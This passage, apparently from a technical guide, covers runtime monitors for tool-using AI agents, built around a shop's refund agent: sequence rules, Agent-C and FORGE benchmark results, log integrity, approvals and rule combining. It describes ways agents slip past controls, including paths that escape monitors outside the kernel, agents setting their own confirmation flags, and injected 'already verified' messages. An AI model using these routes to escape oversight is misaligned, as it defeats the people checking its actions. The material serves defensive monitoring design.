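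*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) describes a compiler that turns formulas with time limits into monitors. For the formula "if the first event is *a*, the second must be *b*", the monitor accepts immediately if the first event is not *a*. Otherwise, it waits for the second event and accepts or rejects. The compiled monitors never give a wrong verdict, but some may stay undecided where a better monitor could reach a verdict. No program can decide in general whether a formula in this logic is satisfiable, so some gaps are to be expected.

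### Agent-C

Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, dates from December 2025. It checks sequence rules while the language model is still producing its next action. Its rule language has five predicates:

| Predicate | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before | If the agent calls one tool, it called another earlier | Open a file before reading it |
| After | If the agent calls one tool, it calls another later | Close every file it opens |
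| Seq | The run contains a call to one tool and then to another | Use a resource, then dispose of it |
| Forall | Every call to a tool meets a condition | Never delete the root folder |
| Exists | At least one call to a tool meets a condition | Create a particular resource |

The conditions can refer to a call's arguments and to stored records, and Before can also use the results of earlier calls. Rule S would look roughly like this, if the authentication tool returns the customer's number:

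```
before(
  refund(order_id=o, amount=.*, method=.*), True,
  f:authenticate(email=.*),
  output(f) != "Error: user not found" &&
  output(f) == state(order_owner(o))
)
```

Here ".*" matches any value, "True" applies the rule to every refund, and the last line binds the login to the order's owner.

Before and Seq are easy to confuse. A session without refunds satisfies the Before rule above, whereas Seq would require every session to contain a login and a refund. Seq is more useful with "not" in front of it, which makes it mean "never B after A". None of the predicates includes a time limit, so the ten-minute confirmation rule would need a different language.

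Joining rules with "or" also needs care. In τ-bench's retail policy, customers may identify themselves by email or by name and zip code. Kamath and colleagues express this as two Before rules joined with "or". Under their translation into logic, the combined rule requires either that every lookup followed an email login or that every lookup followed a name-and-zip login. This makes no difference with one customer per conversation, but if two customers in the same trace used different methods, the rule would block a valid lookup. It's safer to define one login event that covers both methods and write a single rule about it.

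#### Translating a rule for a solver

Agent-C hands each decision to Z3, an SMT solver:

1. It translates the rules into first-order logic, with numbered steps. Rule S becomes "for every step *t* with a refund, there is a step *t*′ < *t* at which the order's owner logged in".
2. It adds the trace so far as a list of facts, with the proposed call at the end.
3. It asks the solver whether any continuation of this trace could satisfy the rules.
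4. If one could, the call may go ahead. Otherwise Agent-C rejects it.

In trace C, no step before the refund contains a login, and no later step can add one there, so the solver finds no solution. An After rule that requires the agent to close any file it opens still allows the agent to open a file, because the agent could close the file later.

When the model stops calling tools, Agent-C adds an "end" event, after which no more calls are allowed, and runs the solver again. If a file is still open, the session ends with an error. The error reports that the agent didn't close the file but doesn't make the agent close it.

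*VIGIL* (2026) also reduces each decision to one solver query. When a trace breaks a rule, the solver returns a set of facts that can't all be true. *VIGIL* uses this set to identify the offending call, which makes the refusal easier to explain.

A set of customers is enough to enforce rule S, so that rule alone doesn't need a solver. A solver becomes useful when many rules involve arithmetic, text and several tools at once. If the rules contradict each other, though, no continuation can satisfy them, so the solver rejects every call from the start.

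#### Checking while the model writes

When Agent-C runs with an open-weight model, it has the model write the tool's name and then the arguments, and checks each argument's type as the model writes it. The solver then checks the completed call. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool's name and has the model try again, with a penalty that discourages the same choice.

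Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so with Claude and GPT-5, Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again. In both cases, if the model hasn't produced an acceptable call after a set number of attempts, it gets an error message with possible reasons.

Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The model completed 42.1% of ordinary retail tasks when Agent-C deleted only the faulty part, and 36.5% when Agent-C prompted it again. Deleting only the faulty part also used 40% fewer output tokens per model call on these tasks.

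#### Results on τ-bench

The tests used τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, plus 17 adversarial tasks for each domain in which a simulated customer tries to get something the policy forbids. Overall, rule conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Kamath and colleagues report that task success, which also requires following the rules, rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

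The results for the ordinary tasks were:

| Model and domain | Conformance without Agent-C | Success without Agent-C | Success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

When these figures are weighted by the number of tasks, success rises from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. The published overall figures are higher, so they must have been averaged differently. Either way, the gain is about three to five percentage points.

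Agent-C made a bigger difference on the adversarial tasks. Without it, Claude followed the rules in 4 of the 17 retail tasks and completed the harmful action in 5. With it, neither model completed any harmful actions. However, Kamath and colleagues count an action as harmful only if it also breaks a rule, so 100% conformance guarantees zero harm by this measure.

The 100% conformance score is close to guaranteed because Agent-C refuses any call that breaks a written rule. The score measures conformance to the rules as written, which may differ from the policy. For example, the retail policy allows refunds to an *existing* gift card, but its formula accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name. Unless the refund tool also checks the card, a refund to one that isn't on the customer's account would count as conforming.

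Task success is the more informative result, since a monitor could also reach 100% conformance by refusing everything. Agent-C raised task success with weaker models too. With Qwen3-32B, a larger open-weight model, success rose from 25.5% to 53.3% on ordinary retail tasks and from 17.3% to 35.8% on airline tasks. AgentSpec rules reached 38.7% on the airline tasks, slightly more than Agent-C, but the agent followed the policy in only 79% of them. Agent-C also took longer, increasing the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

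All of these models date from 2025. Newer ones may break fewer rules unaided, which would leave less for a monitor to improve.

Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules from the policy. With Qwen3-8B on the ordinary retail tasks, these rules scored exactly the same as the hand-written ones. But one of Claude's rules printed in the paper has the Alice and Bob problem. The hand-written rule for reading a user's details requires that the same user has authenticated, while Claude's requires only that somebody has. The customers in the ordinary tasks presumably asked about their own accounts, so this difference wouldn't have affected the scores. Anyone who has a model write sequence rules should check which variables link the two events.

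### Later results

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested another monitor, FORGE, on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from recorded ones. In the runs where FORGE blocked at least one call, compliance improved and task success held up. With 32 agents running at once on the airline tasks, the median check took 0.19 milliseconds on the server and 0.72 milliseconds as measured by the agent's program. Mean running time changed by less than 7%, so checking sequences doesn't have to slow agents as much as Agent-C does.

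Anand and colleagues tested their monitor on 57 retail and 44 airline tasks adapted from τ²-bench. Claude Opus 5 translated each written manual into temporal formulas. When the monitor blocked a call, it also suggested another that would make progress. They counted a task as passed only if all five runs succeeded.

| Model and domain | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, retail | 21% | 40% |
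| GPT-5.4 mini, airline | 34% | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, retail | 23% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, airline | 55% | 64% |

The standard errors are five to eight points, so GPT-5.4 mini's gains look real, but Haiku's could be chance. Even with the monitor, both models failed at least one run in most retail tasks. Small models still struggle to follow the procedure every time, and a monitor that blocks errors can't make an agent carry out the correct steps.

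### Gaps in sequence rules

A sequence rule covers only the orders of events that its author thought of. If the shop adds a tool that changes a customer's email address, a caller might have the agent change Bob's address and then log in as Bob, and S would allow the refund. As with invariants, the shop can address this by reviewing each rule whenever it adds a tool, checking whether the new tool can produce or undermine any event in the rule. Here the shop could require a login before any change of email address and block refunds for a day afterwards. For high-stakes actions, it could list the permitted sequences of steps and have the monitor refuse any other.

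Events can also be spread over several sessions. A monitor that clears its memory after each conversation would lose yesterday's payment dispute and allow today's refund. It can avoid this by storing each fact with whatever the fact concerns, such as a login with the session and a dispute with the order.

When several agents work together, one might read a private file and pass its contents to another, which emails them to a stranger. A separate monitor for each agent would have only half the sequence. The monitors could share one trace, or messages from an agent that has read private data could carry a mark, which the receiver's monitor would add to its state. *SoK* mentions recent work on "causal past" logics for workflows like these. Such logics define an event's past as whatever could have influenced it, so the monitors don't need synchronized clocks. All of this assumes that the trace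 records the relevant events, which Kekatos and colleagues treat as a precondition for any rule about history.

Finally, an agent may cause harm through what it tells people. Anand and colleagues' monitor acts only on tool calls, so they don't consider it suitable for tasks that require conversation with a person. The shop's agent could authenticate Alice, refund the right amount and then tell her the money will arrive tomorrow when it takes ten days. A partial fix is to send important statements through a tool that fills in the amount and date from the shop's records, and to require that tool after every refund. The agent could still contradict the confirmation in its next message, and catching that would require checking what the message means.

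## Recording a history the rules can rely on

The refund agent's rules determine what the shop has to record. For each rule, the developer lists the values its conditions use and where each value comes from.

| Rule | Values it uses | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **I** | The order, amount and payment method of the proposed refund | The tool call |
| **I** | The price paid, the amount already refunded and the original payment method | The order record |
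| **T** | The amount, time and outcome of each refund in the last 24 hours | The payment system |
| **S** | Which customer tried to log in, when, and whether it worked | The authentication tool's result |
| **S** | The order's owner | The order record |

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three results of checking a rule against a record: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the record doesn't contain enough information to tell. The third result follows whenever no relevant entry contains a field the rule needs, however many events the record holds. For example, a log that includes every login but not which customer logged in would leave S undecided for every refund.

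Legal requirements don't replace this exercise. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, with the duty starting in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. But as Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, point out, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. (A refund agent may well not count as high-risk anyway.)

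The monitor should also log the calls it refuses. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, hits a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the procedure or worked around it.

T also needs the outcome of each refund, because a call can time out after the payment has gone through. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes how a program that gets no confirmation may try again and pay the same invoice twice. If the agent paid an $80 refund twice this way and the log held only confirmed payments, T would count $80 when $160 had left the account.

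The monitor can avoid this by recording each attempt separately from its outcome, which may be confirmed, failed or unknown. It also gives each refund an identifier that stays the same when the agent retries. A payment system that recognizes the identifier returns the first result instead of paying again. If the payment system can neither recognize repeats nor report what happened to an earlier request, the monitor can't tell from its own log whether the refund was paid, and someone has to ask the payment provider.

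### Mapping tools to classes of action

The rules refer to refunds and logins, but the trace contains tool names, so each tool must be mapped to a class. A mistake in that mapping affects every verdict that depends on it. The refund rules don't cover a payment tool that is missing from the mapping, like the store-credit tool described earlier. If a harmless tool is wrongly classed as a login, calling it satisfies the login requirement for refunds.

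A person can classify the refund agent's three tools in a few minutes. Classifying hundreds of tools by name saves time but can put tools in the wrong class. In their study of recorded agent runs, Kekatos and colleagues assigned a tool to a class if its name contained certain letters, such as "delete" for destructive actions or "transfer" for financial ones. The letters "ack", meant to find tools that acknowledge a request, also matched "slack". Inviting a user to Slack therefore counted as an approval, and the rules flagged nothing for the rest of the run. The mapping also treated listing past transactions as a financial action.

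Fixing these errors, without changing the rules, raised detection of successful attacks from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered firing on harmless runs from 31.7% to 29.3%. Kekatos and colleagues then compared the corrected mapping with hand labels for 54 tools, and the two agreed fully on 47. Using the hand labels for those 54 would have raised detection to 79.9% and firing on harmless runs to 43.9%, because the keywords had missed some risky tools.

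Another option is to use labels from the people who publish the tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets them mark a tool as read-only or destructive. But these labels are often missing or uninformative:

- Trofimov and Novikov collected the labels of 98,291 tools. Only 12.9% had a label that said whether a tool that can change something is destructive.
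- *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no safety labels on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Each server, which is a program that offers a set of tools, labeled either all of its tools or none.

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a program that looked for destructive tools by their names, labels and descriptions. It missed 83% of the destructive tools in 40 software projects whose tools they had listed in full.

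The cautious default is to treat a tool as destructive unless its label says otherwise. Yao and colleagues estimated the effect of making 25 applications ask the user before every call to such a tool. Among pairs of an application and a destructive tool, the share with no enforced approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But among pairs with a tool that their program had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share in which the application asks the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. A developer can start with this default and then classify by hand the tools that cause most of the questions.

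### Replaying rules on recorded runs

Kekatos and colleagues show how much the record limits the rules. They used MonPoly to apply the five approval rules from their R-Judge test to other collections of agent runs. The rules covered deleting or canceling something, turning off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing a device or its settings.

The largest collection was 6,899 AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. After excluding 96 runs without tool calls, they had 123 harmless runs and 6,680 runs with an attack, which succeeded in 1,931 of them. They also used STAC, a set of 483 attacks in which a series of innocent-looking tool calls leads to a harmful last step, and the 571 R-Judge records described earlier.

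| Runs | Share on which a rule fired |
|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 70.1% (1,354 of 1,931) |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 29.3% (36 of 123) |
| STAC attacks, at the last step | 71.8% (347 of 483) |

Three other monitoring programs fired on the same number of STAC attacks as MonPoly, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the result. But the figures are weak evidence of how well rules on the order of events work, because Kekatos and colleagues found almost no approvals in the records: none in AgentDojo, 6 in STAC and 2 in R-Judge. Without approvals, the rule "no deletion without an earlier approval" fires on every deletion. The five rules in effect checked only the type of action, and a list of forbidden keywords would have worked just as well.

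On banking tasks, the rules fired on 97.4% of successful attacks but also on 79.2% of harmless runs, because moving money is a normal part of banking. On travel tasks, where the agent rarely moved money or sent data, they fired on 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

No collection recorded times either, so Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test rules with time limits. One rule allows the agent to export data only if the user consented within the last 24 hours. MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one after 48 hours. These results confirm that MonPoly handles time limits correctly, but they don't show how well such rules catch real attacks.

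At least one rule fired before the last harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, though typically only one call before. In another 17.7%, the rules fired only at that last call. A monitor that blocked calls might have prevented many of these attacks, but the study replayed old runs and didn't test whether an agent would give up or try another route after a refusal. Across 22 models, detection ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% and firing on harmless runs from 16.7% to 34.8%. A firing rate of 29.3% on harmless runs is too high for blocking calls automatically, especially where harm is rare, and Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the general rules only to select runs for human review.

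### Checking where a value came from

Better records allow more precise rules. For the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced "no transfer without approval" with "no transfer to a payee who hasn't appeared in earlier account data". This rule depends on provenance, the record of where a value in a tool call came from. For emails in office tasks, they similarly required the recipient to have appeared earlier in a field such as a contact or a meeting participant.

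| Rule | Detection | Firing on harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Any sending of data | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

For transfers, firing on harmless runs fell by nearly half, while detection fell by about an eighth. With only 25 harmless runs, the new rule's true firing rate on such runs could be anywhere from about 12% to 43%. Across 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the change removed 75 firings, which suggests that the benefit is real. It couldn't have added any, since the new rule fires only where the old one does.

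An outsider who could write to part of the history was able to mislead the first version of these rules. The repair was to trust a value only if it answers a lookup that the agent itself issued. For transfers, a monitor could do this as follows:

1. When the agent calls a tool that looks up account data, the monitor stores the call's identifier.
2. When a result with that identifier arrives, the monitor adds the payees in it to its set of known payees and deletes the identifier.
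3. It ignores account numbers from every other source, including emails and chat messages.
4. It allows a transfer only if the payee is in the set.

The tools that count as lookups must be on a fixed list. Otherwise, reading the inbox would count as a lookup, and the monitor would record payees from strangers' emails.

Kekatos and colleagues repeated their tampering tests on 403 banking runs and 203 office runs. The tampering's success rate fell from 94% to zero for transfers and from 99% to zero for emails. The rates of detection and false alarms did not change, so a developer who tested only on ordinary runs would see no difference between the two versions.

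The repair doesn't help if an attacker can forge a matching lookup or control the tool that answers it, and it was tested against only one family of tampering. It also can't distinguish a new but legitimate supplier from a thief. Kekatos and colleagues propose asking for explicit confirmation of new payees and trusting only contacts that existed before the session began, but they couldn't test either idea because the recorded runs lack the necessary fields.

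The refund agent needs less of this because its monitor reads the original payment method directly from the order record. For S, the monitor should accept a login only from the authentication tool's response to a call the agent made. A message such as "this customer is already verified" must not change the monitor's state, even if it looks like tool output.

### Twelve fields for each event

Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event. The fields might look like this for the refund in trace D, in which the agent authenticates the owner and makes one valid $80 refund.

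| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | 14:05:10 on June 3 |
| Actor | Refund agent 1 |
| Tool | The refund tool |
| Action | Gives money to a customer |
| Object | Order 1182 |
| Recipient | The card ending in 4471 |
| Source | The order record |
| Approval ID | None needed |
| Session ID | Conversation 907 |
| State before | $0 refunded on this order |
| State after | $80 refunded on this order |
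| Trust domain | The shop's own systems |

The three collections record the tool and the action, and for some runs also the object or recipient. None includes times, approval or session IDs, states or trust domains, although the software that runs the agent could easily record them.

The list has no separate field for a call's amount or outcome. The two states imply the amount here, but they would not if the refund had failed or its outcome were unknown, so the shop should also store the call's full arguments and result. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap in a draft internet standard for agents. The draft's minimum log fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient.

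An approval field is also useless if nobody has a chance to approve anything. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so the user can't respond to its proposals. In τ-bench, users write about seven messages per run, and the agent must ask before it changes anything. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs and found that 52.5% contained an approval before the change, compared with 0.6% for STAC. They couldn't measure detection on τ-bench because it doesn't label any runs as attacks. A collection that combined τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks would test approval rules much better.

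Yao and colleagues examined 41 popular open-source agent applications and toolkits and found that 32 had no approval step by default. Some tools instead require the call to include a flag such as "confirm = true", but the model writes the call, so it can set the flag itself. The approval has to come from a person through a channel that the model can't write to.

An approval also has to be specific. Zhao and colleagues argue that it should cover the action's exact arguments and that a system outside the agent's control should record it. If the manager approves the seventh refund in trace B, the approval page should store the order, amount, payment method and manager's name. The monitor then compares these with the proposed call, so the approval for an $80 refund can't permit a $900 one.

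### Getting every action past the monitor

The trace can only contain actions that reach the monitor, and an agent may be able to act in ways that bypass it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. It also describes eight designs, from no control to a control in the operating system's kernel, the core that manages files, programs and network connections.

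They tested each design with the same 15 actions, seven of them tool calls. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what actually happened.

| Where the control sat | What it checked |
|---|---|
| A gateway between the agent and tools reached over HTTP, the web's standard protocol | Only the tool calls sent over HTTP |
| A gateway that also carries calls to local tools | All the tool calls |
| Inside the agent's software, with or without a gateway | All the tool calls |
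| In the kernel | Seven of the eight other actions, but no tool calls |

With controls both inside the agent's software and at a gateway, the other eight actions still took effect unchecked. They included writing files, starting programs, reading credentials and opening network connections. Blocking the agent's direct network access prevented two of the eight.

According to Toyoda and colleagues' analysis, five of the 15 paths escape every control outside the kernel:

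- A tool's own code opens a file or a network connection directly.
- The agent contacts another program on the same machine, which then acts for it.
- The agent leaves a job with a scheduler to run later.
- A program that the agent started keeps running after the tool call has ended.
- A tool server sends a request back to the agent's software.

Combining several controls outside the kernel doesn't close these gaps. A kernel control can monitor most of the paths but captures little about what an action means. It might record that a program opened a file, but not that the file was part of an $80 refund.

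The tests used fixed actions without a language model and covered only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 come from analysis. The tests also measured only whether a control checked an action, not whether it made the right decision.

The shop's simplest protection is to give the payment system's password only to the monitor. The agent might still start a program or open a connection, but it couldn't use either to pay a refund. The shop can also copy a precaution from Toyoda and colleagues, who began each run only after the control had refused a forbidden test action and logged the refusal. Sending the monitor a fake overpayment whenever it restarts would show whether it is working.

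### Protecting the log

Neither the agent nor the software that runs it should be able to change the monitor's log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the software that runs the agent writes the record. Such records can have gaps even when nobody is trying to hide anything. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, omitted tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 runs. For example, when the model proposed several calls at once, the software rejected them all and saved neither the calls nor the rejection.

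A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible. A hash is a short code computed from some data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log in which each entry's hash covers its sequence number, its contents and the previous entry's hash:

*h*(*i*) = hash of (*h*(*i* − 1), *i*, contents of entry *i*)

If someone changes entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored with it. Recomputing that hash would break the match with entry 51, and so on to the end of the log. Someone with full control of the log could still recompute the whole chain, so the shop should regularly copy the latest hash to a place that the log's operator can't alter. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly points out that others still have to trust the operator who runs an append-only log, which lets users add entries but not change them.

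The shop needs a log that nobody can change, but customers may ask it to delete their data. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers a hash of the sensitive contents instead of the contents themselves, so the shop can erase the contents and still verify the chain.

In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking calls before they ran and keeping a protected log added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds.

A hash chain can't reveal an unrecorded event or show that an entry was true when it was written. Dai and colleagues made an agent's software omit or invent parts of its record in 28 runs, and the record's hash chain passed verification every time. They got much better results by comparing the record with a second one kept outside that software. In one set of tests, this detected 64 of 66 altered records and raised no alarm on 84 unaltered ones.

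The shop already has a second record in the payment provider's statement. Once a day, a program can match the refunds in the two records by their identifiers. A refund that appears only on the statement either bypassed the monitor or is missing from its log. A refund that the log marks as paid but the statement doesn't show probably failed, and the shop may still owe the customer money.

### Identities and clocks across agents

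When several agents work for the shop, the log has to show which of them did what. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an email system that shows four messages from an agent's account, while the agent's log contains only three. A person may have used the same account, so it's impossible to tell from the records who sent the fourth. Each copy of the refund agent therefore needs its own account, separate from staff accounts.

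If one agent passes a task to another, a record of only the agent that made the final call doesn't show who started the task. Nian and colleagues recommend recording the whole chain, from the user through each agent to the tool. The monitor can create an identifier for each customer request and have every program pass it along with its calls.

The history must also identify each customer consistently. If the authentication tool identifies Alice by her email address and the order record uses customer number 3052, comparing the two directly would make S block a legitimate refund. The monitor should use the shop's records to convert the email address to the customer number.

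Differences between clocks can change the result of any rule with a time limit. Suppose a login counts for 30 minutes and the authentication system's clock is five minutes fast. A login at 10:00 is recorded as 10:05, so a monitor with a correct clock would accept it until 10:35. Under T, if one agent's clock is ten minutes slow, its refunds drop out of the 24-hour total ten minutes early. The simplest solution is to ignore the agents' clocks and have the database that holds the shared total timestamp every event.

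That database can also number the events as they arrive, which gives all the monitors the same order. Events may still arrive in a different order from the one in which they happened. A login record that arrives late does little harm, because the monitor refuses the refund and the agent can try again. But if the bank's notice of a payment dispute arrives late, the monitor may allow a refund it should have blocked. For a rule that blocks refunds on disputed payments, the monitor should check with the bank just before each refund instead of waiting for a notice.

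## Combining the rules

When the agent proposes a refund, the monitor applies I, T and S to the same call and gets three verdicts, but it can make only one decision. There are three common ways to get from the verdicts to the decision:

- **Any refusal wins.** A single refusal blocks the call, whatever the other rules return.
- **First match wins.** The monitor works through a list and uses the verdict of the first rule that applies.
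- **Explicit priority.** Each rule has a rank, and the highest-ranked rule that applies decides.

Rules I, T and S can only refuse a refund or give no decision, so all three methods give the same result for them. The methods differ when the shop adds a rule that can permit something. Suppose the new rule is "permit any refund that the manager has approved", and the manager approves an $80 refund on a $60 order. The new rule permits the refund, but rule I refuses it.

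### Three refunds under six combining algorithms

XACML is an OASIS standard language for rules about who may do what in a computer system. In XACML 3.0, a rule can return "permit", "deny", "not applicable" or, if an error stopped the evaluation, "indeterminate". The standard defines several "combining algorithms" for turning these verdicts into one decision.

The table below shows how six of these algorithms handle three refunds. The rule file lists the approval rule first, then I, T and S. For each refund, the order's owner has logged in and the day's refunds are far below $500, so S and T don't fire.

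- **Overpayment.** The manager has approved an $80 refund on a $60 order. The approval rule permits it and I denies it.
- **Missing price.** The manager has approved an $80 refund, but the order record contains no price. The approval rule permits it and I returns an error.
- **Ordinary refund.** The agent proposes a valid $80 refund that needs no approval. No rule applies.

| Algorithm | How it decides | Overpayment | Missing price | Ordinary refund |
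|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Any "deny" wins | Deny | Error | No decision |
| Permit-overrides | Any "permit" wins | Permit | Permit | No decision |
| First-applicable | The first rule that applies decides | Permit | Permit | No decision |
| Only-one-applicable | Exactly one policy may cover the call | Error | Error | Error |
| Deny-unless-permit | Denies unless a rule permits | Permit | Permit | Deny |
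| Permit-unless-deny | Permits unless a rule denies | Deny | Permit | Permit |

Permit-overrides, first-applicable and deny-unless-permit all let the manager's approval cancel rule I. First-applicable does so only because the approval rule comes first in the file. If rule I came first, first-applicable would deny the overpayment, so someone who reordered the rules while tidying the file could change what the shop pays out.

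Only-one-applicable combines policies, which are groups of rules, so the table assumes that each rule has its own policy covering all refunds. More than one policy then covers every refund, and the result is always an error. OASIS dropped this algorithm from its 2024 draft of XACML 4.0. (A 2026 draft, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), carries the XACML 3.0 model over to formats other than XML.)

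Permit-unless-deny blocks the overpayment but allows the refund with the missing price, because an error isn't a denial. Deny-overrides comes closest to what the shop needs. It only fails to reach a decision on the ordinary refund, which the shop can fix by adding a general rule that permits refunds. The overpayment then results in "deny", the refund with the missing price in an error, and the ordinary refund in "permit". A monitor that fails closed refuses everything except a clear "permit".

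The shop could choose the wrong algorithm and not notice for a long time. *Formalizing Semantic Differences Between Combining Algorithms in XACML 3.0 Policies* (2015) points out that two algorithms can be equivalent for a particular set of rules. Once the shop has its general permission, deny-overrides and permit-unless-deny treat refunds differently only when a rule returns an error. The shop therefore has to test a refund with a missing record to tell them apart.

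Errors can also affect a single rule, as when Cedar skips a policy. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a program that turns a written policy into checks on tool calls. If the monitor lacks the fact it needs to test a condition, a rule that blocks a call while the condition holds will allow the call, but a rule that blocks a call until the condition holds will refuse it.

### The order of I, S and T

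Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has rules that deny an action, rules that require the user's approval and rules that allow it. According to Anthropic, it checks them in that order and uses the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. A rule that denies every command for Amazon's cloud service therefore blocks the command for listing stored files, even if another rule allows that command by name.

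Some research systems also put their strictest rules first. *Agentao* (2026) can refuse an operation before it evaluates any ordinary rules. *Springdrift* (2026) ranks eight rules. Any absolute prohibition blocks the action, a limit on a score comes third, and an action that triggers nothing goes ahead. *ActGov* (2026) has a layer of "hard invariants" that deny actions. One of them restricts reading an account balance after a payment, which makes it a sequence rule in the sense used here. It is ranked by its severity rather than its kind, which is the right approach because a hard threshold should outrank an advisory invariant.

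If the shop treats I and S as hard and lets the manager approve refunds above T's limit, a sensible order is I, S, T. I comes first because nothing the agent does next can make an overpayment acceptable, and a customer shouldn't have to log in for a refund she can't have. S comes next because a login usually satisfies it. T comes last because it may involve the manager, who shouldn't have to consider a refund that I or S would block.

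This order affects the explanation and the manager's workload, not whether an unapproved refund goes through. The monitor should still evaluate all three rules and log every verdict. If it stopped at the first refusal, the log of an attempted overpayment to a stranger would show that rule I fired but not that nobody had logged in.

### Approvals and invariants

An approval shows only that a certain person agreed to a certain action. A sequence rule such as "refunds above $200 need a manager's approval first" depends on that fact. Rule I depends on the price, which an approval doesn't change. If the manager approves a $900 refund on an espresso machine that cost $850, the approval satisfies the sequence rule, but I should still refuse the refund.

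The manager may never have compared the two numbers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and that people who see many prompts stop paying close attention. Most of those prompts may well deserve approval. But an approval is weak evidence that somebody checked the price, and the monitor can check it every time.

Approvals also get applied to actions that nobody meant to approve. In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model decides for the user whether to block riskier actions. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that the model let through and found that it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said, or an earlier approval of a similar action, as consent.

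The shop can avoid both problems by storing an approval as a fact that particular rules read, never as a "permit" verdict. Anthropic describes a similar safeguard in its toolkit for building agents, where the deny and ask rules still apply even if a developer's own check returns "allow". Goodwill payments above the price still need their own named exception.

Approvals also need to expire. In the system that Yu and colleagues built, each confirmation covers one attempt, so the agent has to ask again before retrying, even if the tool failed. This prevents the agent from gradually departing from what the user approved as it retries, but it can be a nuisance. When they applied their rules to recorded runs that had passed a benchmark, the rules blocked five of the six calls to one tool, mainly because earlier calls had used up the confirmations.

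With several rules, a call could use up an approval and then fail on a different rule. The monitor can prevent this by separating the checks from the updates:

1. It locks the records and evaluates every rule without changing anything.
2. If any rule refuses, it logs the refusal and leaves T's total, the amount refunded on the order and the approval as they were.
3. If no rule refuses, it updates all three together and passes the call on.

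### Counting refused calls

T's total should leave out refused refunds, because no money has moved. Suppose the total included them, and a customer demanded $80 back on a $60 order. If the agent tried six times and I blocked each attempt, T's total would still rise by $480. The monitor would then refuse an honest customer's $80 refund for exceeding T's limit. Anyone who could persuade the agent to keep requesting refunds that I blocks could stop the shop's refunds for a day.

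Leaving out refused calls also has a drawback, because refused attempts then don't count toward T. The agent could propose $80, then $75, then $70 without triggering it. Rule I would still block every overpayment, but the shop would want to know about the repeated attempts, because an agent that keeps making them is either faulty or under pressure from someone.

The solution is a second threshold that counts refusals instead of dollars. Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the process. The limit of 3 catches an agent that keeps trying to get past one obstacle, and the limit of 20 catches one that mixes refused calls with permitted ones.

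However, a limit on total refusals per session can stop a long session for no good reason. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's tests. At that rate, a session with 5,000 harmless actions would have about 20 false refusals on average. Counting refusals within a time window avoids this problem. For example, the shop could stop a conversation after three refusals by I within an hour.

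Once T has reached its limit, the monitor refuses honest customers all afternoon, and counting those refusals would make the agent look faulty. Refusals by S are often harmless too, since the agent can authenticate the customer and try again.

The new threshold must also not count the refusals it causes. Suppose the monitor blocks all refunds after three refusals in an hour and counts the blocked calls as further refusals. An agent that tries a refund every ten minutes would always have about six refusals in the last hour, so the block would never end.

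### When rule I relies on a wrong price

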